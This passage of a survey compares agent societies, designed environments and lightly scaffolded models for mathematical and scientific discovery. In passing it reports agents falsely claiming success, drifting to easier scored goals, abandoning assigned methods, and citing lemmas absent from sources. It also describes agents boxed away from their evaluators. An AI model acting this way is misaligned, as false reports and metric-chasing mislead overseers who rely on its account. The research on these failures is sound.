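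Chung and Du also point out that the Station needed fewer than 5,000 evaluations for the gene task, while LLM-Tree-Search used roughly 130,000 to 260,000. But LLM-Tree-Search's total covers 87 settings with three runs each, and a single search took only 500 to 1,000 evaluations. The evaluation counts also exclude the computation the Station's agents used for reading, writing and discussion between experiments.

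The gene task still illustrates the argument for long exploration. After many experiments, an agent called Praxis II concluded that the best existing method had reached a dead end. It then read the private notes of Praxis I and found a remark that treating all data points alike can harm performance. From this it got the idea of mixing data from different experiments freely where cells are densely packed and more gently where they are sparse. Praxis II shared the idea publicly at tick 353, and 13 ticks later its program set a new best score. The agents were still using its code more than a thousand ticks later. An evolutionary loop could have preserved Praxis I's program, but it would have lost the remark unless it also kept written observations.

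### The mathematics study of August 2026

Work on gene data and Sokoban provides little evidence about mathematics, where a useful result may be a formula or a proof instead of a score. In *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, Wesley (2026) used the Station on 12 construction problems from the AlphaEvolve catalogue and on two additional case studies. As before, agents from different model families shared a goal and had no coordinator or scripted pipeline.

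The agents obtained new results on five problems. They found an infinite family of finite-field Kakeya sets, kissing configurations with 604 spheres in eleven dimensions, and an improved lower bound for Erdős's minimum overlap problem. They also set records on a discretised version of the Kakeya needle problem, which concerns turning a needle around within a small area, and on the sign uncertainty problem, which concerns where a function and its Fourier transform can last change sign.

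The agents also found infinite families for book Ramsey numbers. A "book" is a set of triangles that share an edge, and the Ramsey number is the smallest number of points at which every two-colouring of the connections must contain a book of a given size in one of the colours. Wesley especially emphasizes the theorems and analyses the agents wrote to explain their constructions, because these make the results easier for mathematicians to build on.

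Even counting the Book Ramsey families as a sixth success, at least eight of the 14 problems and case studies produced nothing that Wesley lists as new. That isn't a poor record on problems AlphaEvolve had already worked on, but it is hard to compare with AlphaEvolve's own, because these 12 problems could be easier or harder than the others Georgiev and colleagues tried. Wesley has released the agents' complete dialogues, proofs and checking code, so other researchers can at least trace where each idea came from.

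### An arena open to anyone's agents

The Station's designers still choose which agents take part, while EinsteinArena, a platform from Together AI, lets people bring their own. It offers a set of open problems, each with an evaluator, a public leaderboard and a discussion forum. An agent can download earlier solutions, submit a better one, ask a question or ignore the forum. The agents run on different models, and nobody assigns them roles.

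By May 2026, agents on the platform had found 12 solutions better than any previous human or AI result, one more than the 11 in Together AI's announcement. The best-known solution raised the lower bound on the kissing number in eleven dimensions from 593 to 604. According to *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026), agents reached this bound by building on one another's discoveries.

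Another of the 12 concerns the second autocorrelation inequality. Start with a non-negative function f and combine it with itself to get g(t), which measures how much f(x) and f(t − x) overlap. The problem is to find the largest possible value of

∫g² / (∫g × max g).

This ratio cannot exceed 1, and it is close to 1 when g is nearly flat wherever it isn't zero. Any specific f gives a lower bound on the best possible ratio. AlphaEvolve had reached 0.9610 with a step function made of 50,000 intervals.

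On EinsteinArena, an agent from Together AI doubled the number of intervals to 100,000. Four other agents refined that solution, and one of them, JSAgent, reached 0.962214. Another, ClaudeExplorer, then increased the number to 400,000 intervals and reached 0.962643. Several agents used Dinkelbach optimisation, which maximises a ratio N/D by repeatedly maximising N − λD and updating λ from the result.

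This looks like genuine cooperation, but it is only moderate evidence for giving agents freedom. Much of the progress came with finer grids, which the designers of a fixed loop could also have used. The organisers inferred who had built on whom from similarities between submissions, so their history of the record is partly inference. Outside users supply the agents, and some of those agents may have had elaborate scaffolds. The platform shows that open sharing can work, but it doesn't show how free each participant was.

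The organisers also acknowledge that a leaderboard may encourage agents to chase small improvements instead of directions that take longer to produce results. The forum has a weakness too, because a long list of failed attempts helps other agents only if someone explains why the attempts failed.

A third design would coordinate agents through a market. Agents would have budgets and use prices, rather than papers or a leaderboard, to divide the work. An agent that needed a lemma or a large computation could offer payment for it, and other agents could bid to supply it. No coordinator would need to know in advance which direction was promising, because agents would reveal their own estimates by how much they were willing to pay.

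The difficulty is deciding what earns money. An evaluator can pay for a denser packing, but it has no obvious way to price an unexpected theorem, and agents paid for scores have the same reason to chase small gains as agents on a leaderboard. Neither the Station nor EinsteinArena uses prices to divide the work, so their results don't show whether a market would do better.

### Did freedom cause the discoveries?

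A few successes from long runs are not enough to show that agents do better when they choose their own directions. The Station's run on gene data lasted more than 1,400 ticks, and almost any reasonable method has more chances to succeed in a run that long. Readers can tell from the dialogues that an agent got an idea from its predecessor's notes, but not whether a fixed loop with the same models and budget would have found something as good.

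*Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* reports an autonomous investigation that improved the lower bound on the kissing number in 19 dimensions. The improvements came from a sequence of different structural discoveries rather than a single optimisation procedure, as Chung and Du's argument would predict. But the same paper also describes PackingStar, whose designers turned the problem into a two-player game of filling in a matrix and trained a system to play it. PackingStar found new constructions across dimensions 25 to 31. Freedom to choose a research direction is evidently not necessary for new kissing-number results, even if it helps.

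The best comparison comes from Du and Chung's rediscovery tests, which were in machine learning. They ran the Station three times on each of three tasks and gave the other systems the same total time for experiments. The Station recovered 62.7% of the hidden papers' findings on average. Codex Multiagent-v2, in which a root agent delegates work to others, recovered 15.4%, and AI Scientist-v2, which uses a centrally managed tree search, recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on the model.

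This large gap has several possible explanations. The Station combined models from three companies, while each competing system used one model at a time. Equal experiment time also doesn't guarantee equal model computation. This Station was not entirely free either, because a Supervisor agent held the others to their research plans and regular prompts made them reconsider their direction. Without the Supervisor and those prompts, it still recovered 57.9% of the findings on one task, where no competing system averaged more than 19.2%. The shared environment therefore seems likely to have contributed something, but the test can't distinguish the effect of free choice from that of mixing models or sharing papers.

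In a less formal comparison, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a short description of a field, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to make real progress without stopping. They supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part of this work they had checked, but estimate that a full review would take them months.

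Gusev and Bernal Neira also report that this simple approach succeeded where their earlier tools had not. Most of the output came from the newest models available at the time, so better models may explain much of the difference. They claim only that their procedure already produces work worth reviewing, not that it is the best one.

Other failed runs suggest that more structure can help. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) presents a workflow with three designed modes, in which the system chooses and revises intermediate questions for explicit mathematical reasons. The workflow produced results on three long-standing problems, including a proof of Le Gall's 2014 conjecture about random triangulations. On two of the three, runs of the same underlying system without the modes did not reach the target. Those runs took place under different operating conditions, so they give reason not to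 assume that structure is useless, but they don't measure how much it helps.

Free agents also have trouble recognising which ideas are worth pursuing. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. People set the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers. The agents developed some good habits that nobody had imposed, such as openly correcting themselves before publishing, which 20 of the 62 agents at the laboratory that started the project did. But the agents were better at checking results than at producing new ideas. Most of their experiments were on language models, so these findings may not hold for mathematics.

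Du and Chung found a similar weakness in the Station. It did worst, at 41.9%, on a task that left the agents more choice over their research direction. The agents were supposed to study how a type of neural network represents time, but they often worked on improving the network's memory instead, which gave them a convenient score to follow. On another task, an author of the hidden paper rated 24 research proposals that went beyond the paper's own findings. Three quarters scored only 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details that would have revealed little about the main question.

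## The case for free agents inside designed limits

A designer can respond to the bad habits of the Station's agents without going back to a fixed pipeline. The agent still chooses its method, while the designer controls its surroundings: what it may touch, what records it keeps, how long it may run and when a person can step in. Xin, Siow and colleagues (2026), in *EurekAgent*, call this "environment engineering". They compare the agent to a capable PhD student, who needs accurate feedback, colleagues and a supervisor but not minute-by-minute instructions. They argue that coding agents are now good enough to find their own methods on a task with a clear score, but can't yet work reliably unless someone protects the evaluator and the records from them.

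### How EurekAgent divides the work

The user of EurekAgent supplies a problem description, an evaluator, the required format for answers and limits on time and money. Ordinary coding agents then work in three stages:

1. **Prepare.** One agent reads the task, installs the software it needs and checks that the evaluator responds. If something is broken or ambiguous, it can stop and ask a person. This stage happens once.
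2. **Propose.** An agent reads the ranked results of earlier rounds, looks into the code behind them if it wants to, searches the web and writes down several hypotheses. Each has to be detailed enough for another agent to start work on it.
3. **Implement.** A separate agent takes up each hypothesis, in parallel with the others. It tests, submits and revises solutions until its time runs out, and it may move away from the hypothesis it started with. EurekAgent then ranks all the valid submissions and returns to the second stage.

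For the 26-circle problem, Xin and colleagues allowed five rounds with up to three hypotheses each, 20 minutes for each proposal stage, and two hours for each implementation. These limits allowed at most 15 attempts in just under twelve hours, plus preparation.

Four kinds of limit apply throughout.

| Kind of limit | What it allows | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent has a command line, its own Python environment, a browser and web search | It works in an isolated container and cannot read or change the evaluator |
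| Records | It can read all files, code and scores from earlier rounds | It has to describe each new version of its solution, and only the system can write official scores |
| Budgets | It can check how much time is left | The system warns it if a deadline is near and required files are missing, and stops the run when the money is gone |
| Human oversight | It can ask for clarification during preparation | A person can watch every session and send it instructions |

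Most of these rules protect the integrity of the work, but some also shape the research. For example, agents in the same round cannot see one another's solutions, because Xin and colleagues wanted to stop them from settling on one idea too early.

The outer loop is fixed too. No agent can skip the proposal stage or spend ten hours on one idea. An agent has to stop after two hours even if it is close to something good, and its approach survives only if the next proposer chooses to continue it. EurekAgent is in effect a pipeline with very large steps, and the agent is free within each step.

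### Three narrow records

Xin and colleagues ran EurekAgent with Claude Code and GLM-5.1, a model with freely available weights. They report new records on three mathematical problems. One is the first autocorrelation inequality, which is related to the second one described earlier. The goal is to find how low the highest point of g can be when f has a fixed total and is zero outside an interval of fixed length.

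| Problem | Better is | EurekAgent | Earlier AI result used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles | Higher | 2.635999 | 2.635986 |
| Minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380870 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.502861 | 1.502863 |

The circle packing cost about $11 in model fees, and the three problems averaged under $17. The systems behind the earlier results retrained their models during the search, which EurekAgent does not do, so reaching the same level this cheaply is impressive.

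EurekAgent's records are less convincing. The circle evaluator tolerates overlaps of up to one millionth, so anyone can take a valid packing, make all 26 radii half a millionth larger and still pass. That adds 0.000013 to the sum of the radii, which is exactly EurekAgent's margin over the earlier system. Both systems worked under the same tolerance, so the comparison was fair, but the gain could come from using the tolerance more fully instead of from a better arrangement. On minimum overlap, where lower is better, Liu and colleagues' 0.38086945 is marginally lower than EurekAgent's figure.

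It is also unclear how much the four kinds of limit contributed, because Xin and colleagues did not run the same agents with some of the limits removed. Their results show that agents can do well inside this environment, but not whether they would have done worse outside it.

### Four attempts with less support

Some evidence for the limits comes from projects that had fewer of them. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, tried to have language models turn an idea into a finished machine-learning paper with as little surrounding code as possible. The system still used six agents with assigned roles, and people helped select the ideas and stopped most of the failing experiments. Three of the four projects failed, and a conference for papers with AI first authors accepted the paper from the fourth.

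Trehan and Chopra describe six recurring problems. Agents fell back on outdated software from their training, even when instructed not to. They lost track of earlier decisions, reported successes that had not happened, and drifted from the plan when it became difficult. One agent was supposed to combine a learned model of an environment with a planner that searches a tree of possible actions. When training hit time limits after 1% of the steps, the agent switched to a simpler standard method, abandoning the idea it was meant to test.

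The last two problems concern judgement. The agents lacked the practical knowledge that researchers rarely write down, so they went ahead with a comparison even though their baseline performed 95% below its published level. They also had weak scientific taste and, for example, planned an experiment with a single random seed.

Trehan and Chopra propose remedies that look a lot like EurekAgent's environment. They recommend checking every stage against raw data instead of the agent's own summary, keeping full logs, separating the writing of code from running it, and leaving technical details until they are needed. These measures should help with drift, forgetting and false claims of success, but it is harder to see how logs would help an agent that has chosen an uninteresting question.

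This small study used models from 2025 and had no controlled comparisons, and agents have since become much better at the practical work. They have improved less at the rest of the research work, judging by *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). There, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors graded the output and found no substantial progress on the questions.

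### Limits for research without a score

EurekAgent's agents always have a number to improve. Du and Chung wanted to know what happens when agents don't have one, and they added two limits to the Station that directly concern the choice of question.

One is a Supervisor, a GPT-5.5 agent that has already published a paper in the Station and can no longer run experiments or publish once it takes the role. Every other mature agent has to send it a proposal that states a research direction, explains why a serious human researcher would care about it, and commits to it for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor checks progress about every ten ticks and refuses almost all requests to change direction early. It may not suggest directions itself.

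The other is Meta Reflection, which makes an agent stop every 50 ticks and review its own work as an outside expert would. The system picks a prompt at random from a list that covers problems such as overclaiming, following the crowd and writing endless diagnostic tools to look productive. GPT-5.5 writes all the reviews, whichever model the agent normally runs on.

Meta Reflection intervenes more than the Supervisor does. Several of its prompts call for new ideas or a detailed 60-tick plan, which the agent is supposed to follow. One agent was studying how a game-playing network tracks walls and corridors. After a review found that this had little to do with planning, the agent applied the same analysis to the movable boxes. That was a better question, but it came from a review that the designers had scheduled and assigned to a model they chose.

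### The three hidden papers

Du and Chung used this version of the Station for the rediscovery tests described earlier. The agents had no web access, but they received each hidden paper's research question and the materials needed to study it. The questions were whether a network trained to play a box-pushing game forms internal plans, whether a language model's outputs have a simple structure that makes them predictable from one another, and how a recurrent network, which processes its input step by step, represents time. The figures for these tests are the average share of the papers' findings that each system recovered.

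| Question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2, range over three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans in a game-playing network | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Structure in language-model outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Time in recurrent networks | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Removing the Supervisor and Meta Reflection cut the Station's result on the first question to 57.9%, and the average time an agent spent on one direction from 67.0 to 55.5 ticks. The biggest loss was in findings that required several steps, where an agent had to locate a plan inside the network and then change it to see whether the network behaved differently. This fits the idea that agents give up too early. But Du and Chung tested only one question and removed both mechanisms at once, so the drop could come from less persistence, the loss of GPT-5.5's advice,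 or both.

Before the runs began, Du and Chung fixed the list of findings that would earn credit. A GPT-5.5 grader gave credit only if a report stated a finding and supported it with evidence. Each run produced three reports, and the grader marked each one three times. As a check, an author of the planning paper judged six reports without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with the automatic grades on 64 of 66 decisions.

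That check covers only one of the three questions, though, and Chung co-wrote the planning paper. The other two questions come from papers by other researchers, so they deserve more weight. The Station's lead on those two is smaller but still large. The models may also have seen some of the findings in training, although Du and Chung report that the models produced few of them when asked directly.

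The Station's experiments took about 44, 18 and 64 hours on the three questions, and the competing systems had at least as much time. Differences in how much text the models generated probably don't explain the gap in results. AI Scientist-v2 generated more text than the Station in most cases. By tick 100, the Station had recovered 61.2% of the findings, and on the planning question it had generated about as much text as Codex Multiagent-v2 did in its entire run.

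This early result fits poorly with Chung and Du's argument that discovery comes from long exploration, because another 200 ticks raised the average by only 1.5 percentage points. The agents may have found other things in that time, but they found little more of what the human researchers had considered important.

Agreement with published findings is also an imperfect measure of good research. On one of the two tasks without a hidden paper, the agents studied how a language model can pass on a trait, such as a preference for cats, through training data unrelated to cats. They found that the trait transferred best when the trainable part of the receiving model was intermediate in size. A human team independently reported the same pattern. Later work showed that the pattern both had found disappears with enough data and a learning rate tuned to each size.

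### The streetlight effect

Du and Chung attribute many of the agents' poor choices to the streetlight effect, named after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. An agent with no measure of scientific value tends to pick a question that is easy to investigate and then argue that it is important. The agents that drifted into improving a recurrent network's memory are an example.

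The competing systems seem to have had the problem more severely. On the language-model question, almost all their findings concerned whether the structure exists, and they rarely investigated how it could be used. The Station's agents went further and showed that the same relationships hold in new contexts, but even they recovered only 18.5% of the findings on practical consequences.

The Supervisor only partly solves this problem. It has instructions to approve almost any complete proposal, so it holds an agent to its question whether that question is dull or good. Du and Chung accept that the agents' judgement still differs from researchers' judgement, as the low ratings for the agents' extra proposals suggested.

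Newer models have not obviously solved this. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, recent papers on language processing and asked for small experiments worth running. Other agents then ran the experiments, and AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models also ranked their own proposals, but Kanke found no evidence that their top choice was better than the one they had written down first.

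The proposals were also surprisingly alike. For one paper, the four larger models produced eight sets of experiments, and all eight began with the same check of the same argument. Mixing models, as the Station does, may therefore give less variety than expected.

Researchers disagree about where agents go wrong. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that agents share many of a research community's broad directions but seldom arrive at the concrete approaches it goes on to pursue. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) found a difference in the directions themselves, with eight models repeatedly preferring next steps other than those a paper's authors had recommended. An unusual choice can be a good one, since authors can be wrong, but *IdeaTaste* found that proposals that departed from human research tended to be weaker, not just overlooked.

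### Which true statements are worth having

All of these tests were in machine learning or related fields, where an experiment gives some indication of whether an idea is promising. In mathematics, a proof can settle whether a statement is true, but true statements are easy to produce. In a deliberately silly example from *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) join ten true statements in pairs with "and", then repeat the process on the results. Three rounds produce roughly a hundred million true statements, none of them interesting. Their criteria for autonomous mathematical discovery therefore require an agent to select a few of its results, justify the selection and have it validated independently.

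There is some reason to think agents could learn to do this. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) tried to predict which mathlib theorems contributors had listed as main results. A simple model used features such as the length of the statement and the proof, and the range of subfields the proof draws on. Given a main result and another theorem from the same subfield, it ranked the main result higher in 78% of cases. A language model given only the statements did so in 76% of cases, and the two models combined did so in 81%. Much the same features predicted main results across subfields.

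But every theorem in mathlib is there because somebody thought it worth including, so telling a main result from a supporting lemma there is probably easier than finding the one good idea among thousands that a machine has produced.

Another approach is to work on a question only after it has survived criticism. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026), a referee agent has $3.50 and 60 steps to decide whether a strong researcher should spend substantial time on a conjecture. It must look for signs that the conjecture is false, already known, easy or a routine variation. *MECA* (2026) similarly has critic agents audit the conjectures that explorer agents build. Criticism can remove many bad questions, but whether a variation is "routine" is still a matter of taste, and the referee may share the taste of the agent that proposed the conjecture.

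### Rediscovering homology

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* that nobody needs to define an interesting question if the pressures on the system are right. Their test case goes back to Euler, who noticed that the numbers of corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F) of a solid satisfy V − E + F = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The formula fails for a picture frame, which gives 0 because it has a hole. Mathematicians eventually explained the difference with homology, which detects holes using linear algebra.

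For a surface made of triangles, one matrix records which points each edge connects, and another records which edges surround each triangle. b₁ is the nullity of the first matrix (the number of independent directions it sends to zero) minus the rank of the second (the number of independent directions it preserves). It is 0 for a sphere and 2 for the surface of a doughnut.

The system has two agents, but they are small programs trained by reinforcement learning, not language models. A round goes as follows:

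1. The Skeptical agent decides which surfaces the Conjecturing agent can see, and can use this to bring in counterexamples.
2. The Conjecturing agent steers a formula-fitting program, which combines the sizes, ranks and nullities of the matrices into a statement.
3. An automatic prover tries to prove the statement and reports only success or failure.
4. A non-trivial proof ends the round, with a large reward for the Conjecturing agent and an equally large penalty for the Skeptical agent. Otherwise they continue for up to 50 attempts.

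The Conjecturing agent also gets a small reward for longer statements. It gets no specific reward for finding b₁ or V − E + F, yet the full system produced statements that connect the two.

Unlike Xin and colleagues, Aggarwal and colleagues removed parts of their system to see which ones mattered. On spheres and doughnuts, b₁ appeared in 5.7% of the full system's statements. The share fell to 3.2% without a reward for provable statements and to 4.6% without the Skeptical agent, though the second difference is within the margin of error. The formula-fitting program alone produced 750 statements, none of which contained b₁. V − E + F, which is easier to spot as a pattern, appeared about equally often in all three versions with trained agents. So feedback from proofs seems to have helped most with the less obvious concept, which is also the one mathematicians arrived at by attempting proofs.

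People still did much of the work. They chose the surfaces and supplied ranks and nullities as the vocabulary, so computing b₁ took only one subtraction. They also knew what they hoped to find. On a new problem, choosing the vocabulary might be the hardest part.

Language models had trouble with a similar task, even though their training had covered homology. Aggarwal and colleagues gave them the data for the spheres and doughnuts as unlabelled rows of numbers and asked for a mathematically interesting formula. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the homology in 12 of 60 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in none. When the prompt hinted at "invariants of shape", Fable succeeded in all ten runs and Astra in one. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 found that there were always three edges for every two triangles, but then connected the data to neighbouring fractions in number theory. Aggarwal and colleagues counted this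 as a failure, although part of the pattern was real. The test measures whether a model picks out the pattern a topologist would find interesting, so a model can fail it while reasoning correctly about the numbers.

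## The case that a strong model needs little scaffolding

Pipelines, agent societies and designed environments are all based on the assumption that the program around a model strongly affects what the model can discover. Some researchers doubt this and think that the model's strength matters far more, and that elaborate scaffolds lose their value as models improve.

One of their best examples is the unit distance problem, in which Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this with an infinite family of better arrangements. OpenAI says the model was a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics or "scaffolded to search through proof strategies".

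The argument is that designers build scaffolds around a particular model's weaknesses, adding a memory if it forgets things or a reviewer if it overlooks its own mistakes. The next model may forget less and check its work better, but the scaffold still makes it take the extra steps and may keep it from using a better method of its own. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, connects this with the "bitter lesson", the claim in AI research that general methods with more computing eventually beat methods built on human expertise. He suggests it may be better to provide simple tools and leave their use to the model.

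Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* describes the strongest current systems as typically agentic harnesses. Gergely Bérczi, the mathematician in the title, has worked on two such systems, so he has a stake in the matter. His view is compatible with the view that a strong model needs little scaffolding, because a scaffolded model could lead at any given moment and still be overtaken by the next model running without a scaffold.

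### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI had already published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science in August 2026. The model produced the arguments and OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000 in tokens, in a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

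The release of October 6 was much larger, with 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through OpenAI's figures:

- OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so it obtained a result on roughly 9% of them.
- The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems. That is 6% of the problems posed.
- It solved special cases of another 27%.
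- Of the 372 results, 78 are counterexamples, and most of the rest are general proofs.

The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. They also point out that this is too little computing for the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. At three hours each, the 372 results come to 1,116 hours, which 10,000 agents working at the same rate would use up in under seven minutes.

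Most of these results therefore seem to have come from something close to one long session per problem, without a large organisation of agents. It is hard to say how close, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, along with summaries of the model's reasoning. A three-hour budget could cover a single attempt, or several short attempts and a check.

The three-hour figure also covers only the problems on which the model got results. If the model spent as long on each problem it failed to solve, the total would be about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per result and 51 per full solution. That would still be little time for an open problem, but including the failures gives a better basis for comparing this approach with others.

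At least one of the most important results did not come from the standard procedure. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin region that keeps narrowing. Leech and colleagues take OpenAI's remark about the procedure to mean that this proof needed far more than three hours of computing. The proof is strong evidence of what the model can do, but not of what it can do with little support.

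Another paper shows why the amount of computing used for a single result can be misleading. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, so a full account of the computing behind it would have to include theirs.

### Freedom of method without freedom of direction

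A model given one problem and one prompt can look for a proof or a counterexample, borrow a technique from another field, introduce its own lemmas and abandon an approach at any point. No designer has set the order of these steps. In these respects it has more autonomy than the model in AlphaEvolve, which only rewrites programs that fixed rules have selected.

But the model has no say over the direction of the research. OpenAI chose the problems, and the form of each problem determined what would count as success. The model can't drop a dull question for a better one, as the Station's agents can, and it gets no credit for following up a surprising lemma unrelated to the answer. The October release is therefore little evidence of whether a strong model without a scaffold would choose good questions, the task the Station's agents did worst at.

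*First Proof* (2026), the best public test of this approach, acknowledges the same limitation. It tests only the final and most clearly specified stage of research, where mathematicians already understand the question and the framework around it.

### First Proof's first batch

First Proof tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. For the first batch, in February 2026, the organisers took ten lemmas from their own unreleased papers and gave everybody a week to prove them.

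Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the best public models proved two of the problems in the organisers' own tests. Amateurs and professional mathematicians then built scaffolds in which several models looked for one another's mistakes. Together, these efforts solved one more problem. OpenAI's internal model appeared to solve five and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, although experts disagreed about one of the six. Each company solved problems the other did not, and between them they solved eight at least in part.

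Scientific American says the gap between three problems and eight may exist because the companies had stronger unreleased models, better internal scaffolds or undisclosed help from mathematicians. Google's team said that no human had intervened, but Aletheia does have a scaffold, which generates, verifies and revises solutions in a cycle. OpenAI said its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts.

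A person who picks the best attempt does by hand what a scaffold's selection step does automatically, so OpenAI's five proofs don't show that a strong model needs no scaffold. Nor do Aletheia's six show that its scaffold made the difference. The outside scaffolds' failure is more informative because those groups used public models. Adding structure to those models led to one more solved problem, while the companies solved at least five more, and a stronger model is the most natural explanation for much of that.

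### A controlled second batch

The second batch, in June 2026, removed most of these uncertainties. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran every system themselves, allowed only publicly available models and gave each system 24 hours without human interaction. About 30 expert referees then graded the anonymous solutions as they would journal submissions. In the table, a solution passes if the editors judged it essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions.

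| System | Design | Passed, out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | One prompt for each problem | 5 | $117 |
| ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus | Scaffold built mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | Scaffold built on GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| Momus, from Princeton | Scaffold built on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received a short prompt to produce a complete and rigorous proof with careful citations, and not to return until it had one. With this prompt, it matched the UCLA scaffold's score for about a fortieth of the cost. Momus scored far lower than any of the systems built on OpenAI's model, but at least four of its calls showed signs of a technical fault, so its score may understate how well the design works.

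These results and the way the organisers selected the problems both fit the view that the model matters most. In April the organisers tried ordinary GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on each candidate problem for up to 30 minutes, and none of these models solved any of the final ten. They could not test ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in advance because OpenAI did not offer it with the necessary data protection, but with one prompt it went on to solve half of them. However, users can't see how OpenAI organises the work inside ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so a single prompt may start more than one line of reasoning.

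ProofCouncil produced nothing on problem 6 because OpenAI's service kept returning errors until the scaffold ran out of time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed that problem with an answer from a separate retry. Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed too, which would have made the comparison seven against five.

The two problems that only ProofCouncil passed show the benefit of its extra spending. Problem 5 was to determine whether a certain randomly fluctuating system can have more than one long-run equilibrium. Three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks to prove that it can't. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer cost $11 and was presented as a complete proof, but it used a theorem that holds almost everywhere as though it held everywhere. The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble spotting the mistake. ProofCouncil's proof cost $313. It was correct, differed from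 the human one, and established a stronger intermediate result.

In Problem 3, a collection of weights adds up to 1, and each weight is included independently with probability p. The task is to find every p for which the included weights total at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro based its answer on two lemmas that do not appear in the sources it cited. ProofCouncil found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 other than 1/2, and proved the inequality for two families of values of p, one of which the referees considered new. Its answer was incomplete, but the referees judged its results correct and asked only for minor revisions.

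The organisers could have run ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on the whole set of problems 27 times for the price of ProofCouncil's run. It might have solved as many that way. But someone would have had to read all 27 proofs of each problem to know which to trust, and experts took two days to referee just 39 solutions. Repeating a simple method is an alternative to a scaffold only when checking answers takes little work. For proofs in ordinary mathematical language, much of what a scaffold does is choose which answer to show people.

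The teams had tried to make their scaffolds check citations, but the referees still found missing and incorrect references throughout. On problem 4, the UCLA scaffold proved a weaker theorem than the one in the question, and the editors rejected its answer. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that a scaffold can improve on its base model, but at a substantial cost. They planned a similar third batch for August to October 2026.

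### Google DeepMind's basic and full agents

Computer-checked proofs provide a better test, because Lean can reject wrong answers without taking up an expert's time. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) built a simple agent and an elaborate one around the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a framework called AlphaProof Nexus.

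The basic agent works like this:

1. It receives a Lean file that contains the theorem, with the word "sorry" where the proof should be. Lean accepts this word as a placeholder for a missing argument.
2. The model edits the file, and after each edit Lean reports any errors.
3. If placeholders remain at the end of a session, the model writes down what it learned as a comment in the file, and a new session begins from there.
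4. When no placeholders remain, a separate checker confirms that the theorem has not changed and that the proof adds no new axioms.

Many copies of the agent can run at once. They share nothing, and all of them stop when one finds a proof.

The full agent can also send any missing step to AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's specialised theorem prover, and use evolutionary search. Copies of the agent store their unfinished proofs in a shared database and continue each other's work. Since Lean provides no useful score for an unfinished proof, a cheaper model ranks the proofs seven at a time by how promising they look. The system converts these rankings into chess-style ratings and favours highly rated proofs, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried.

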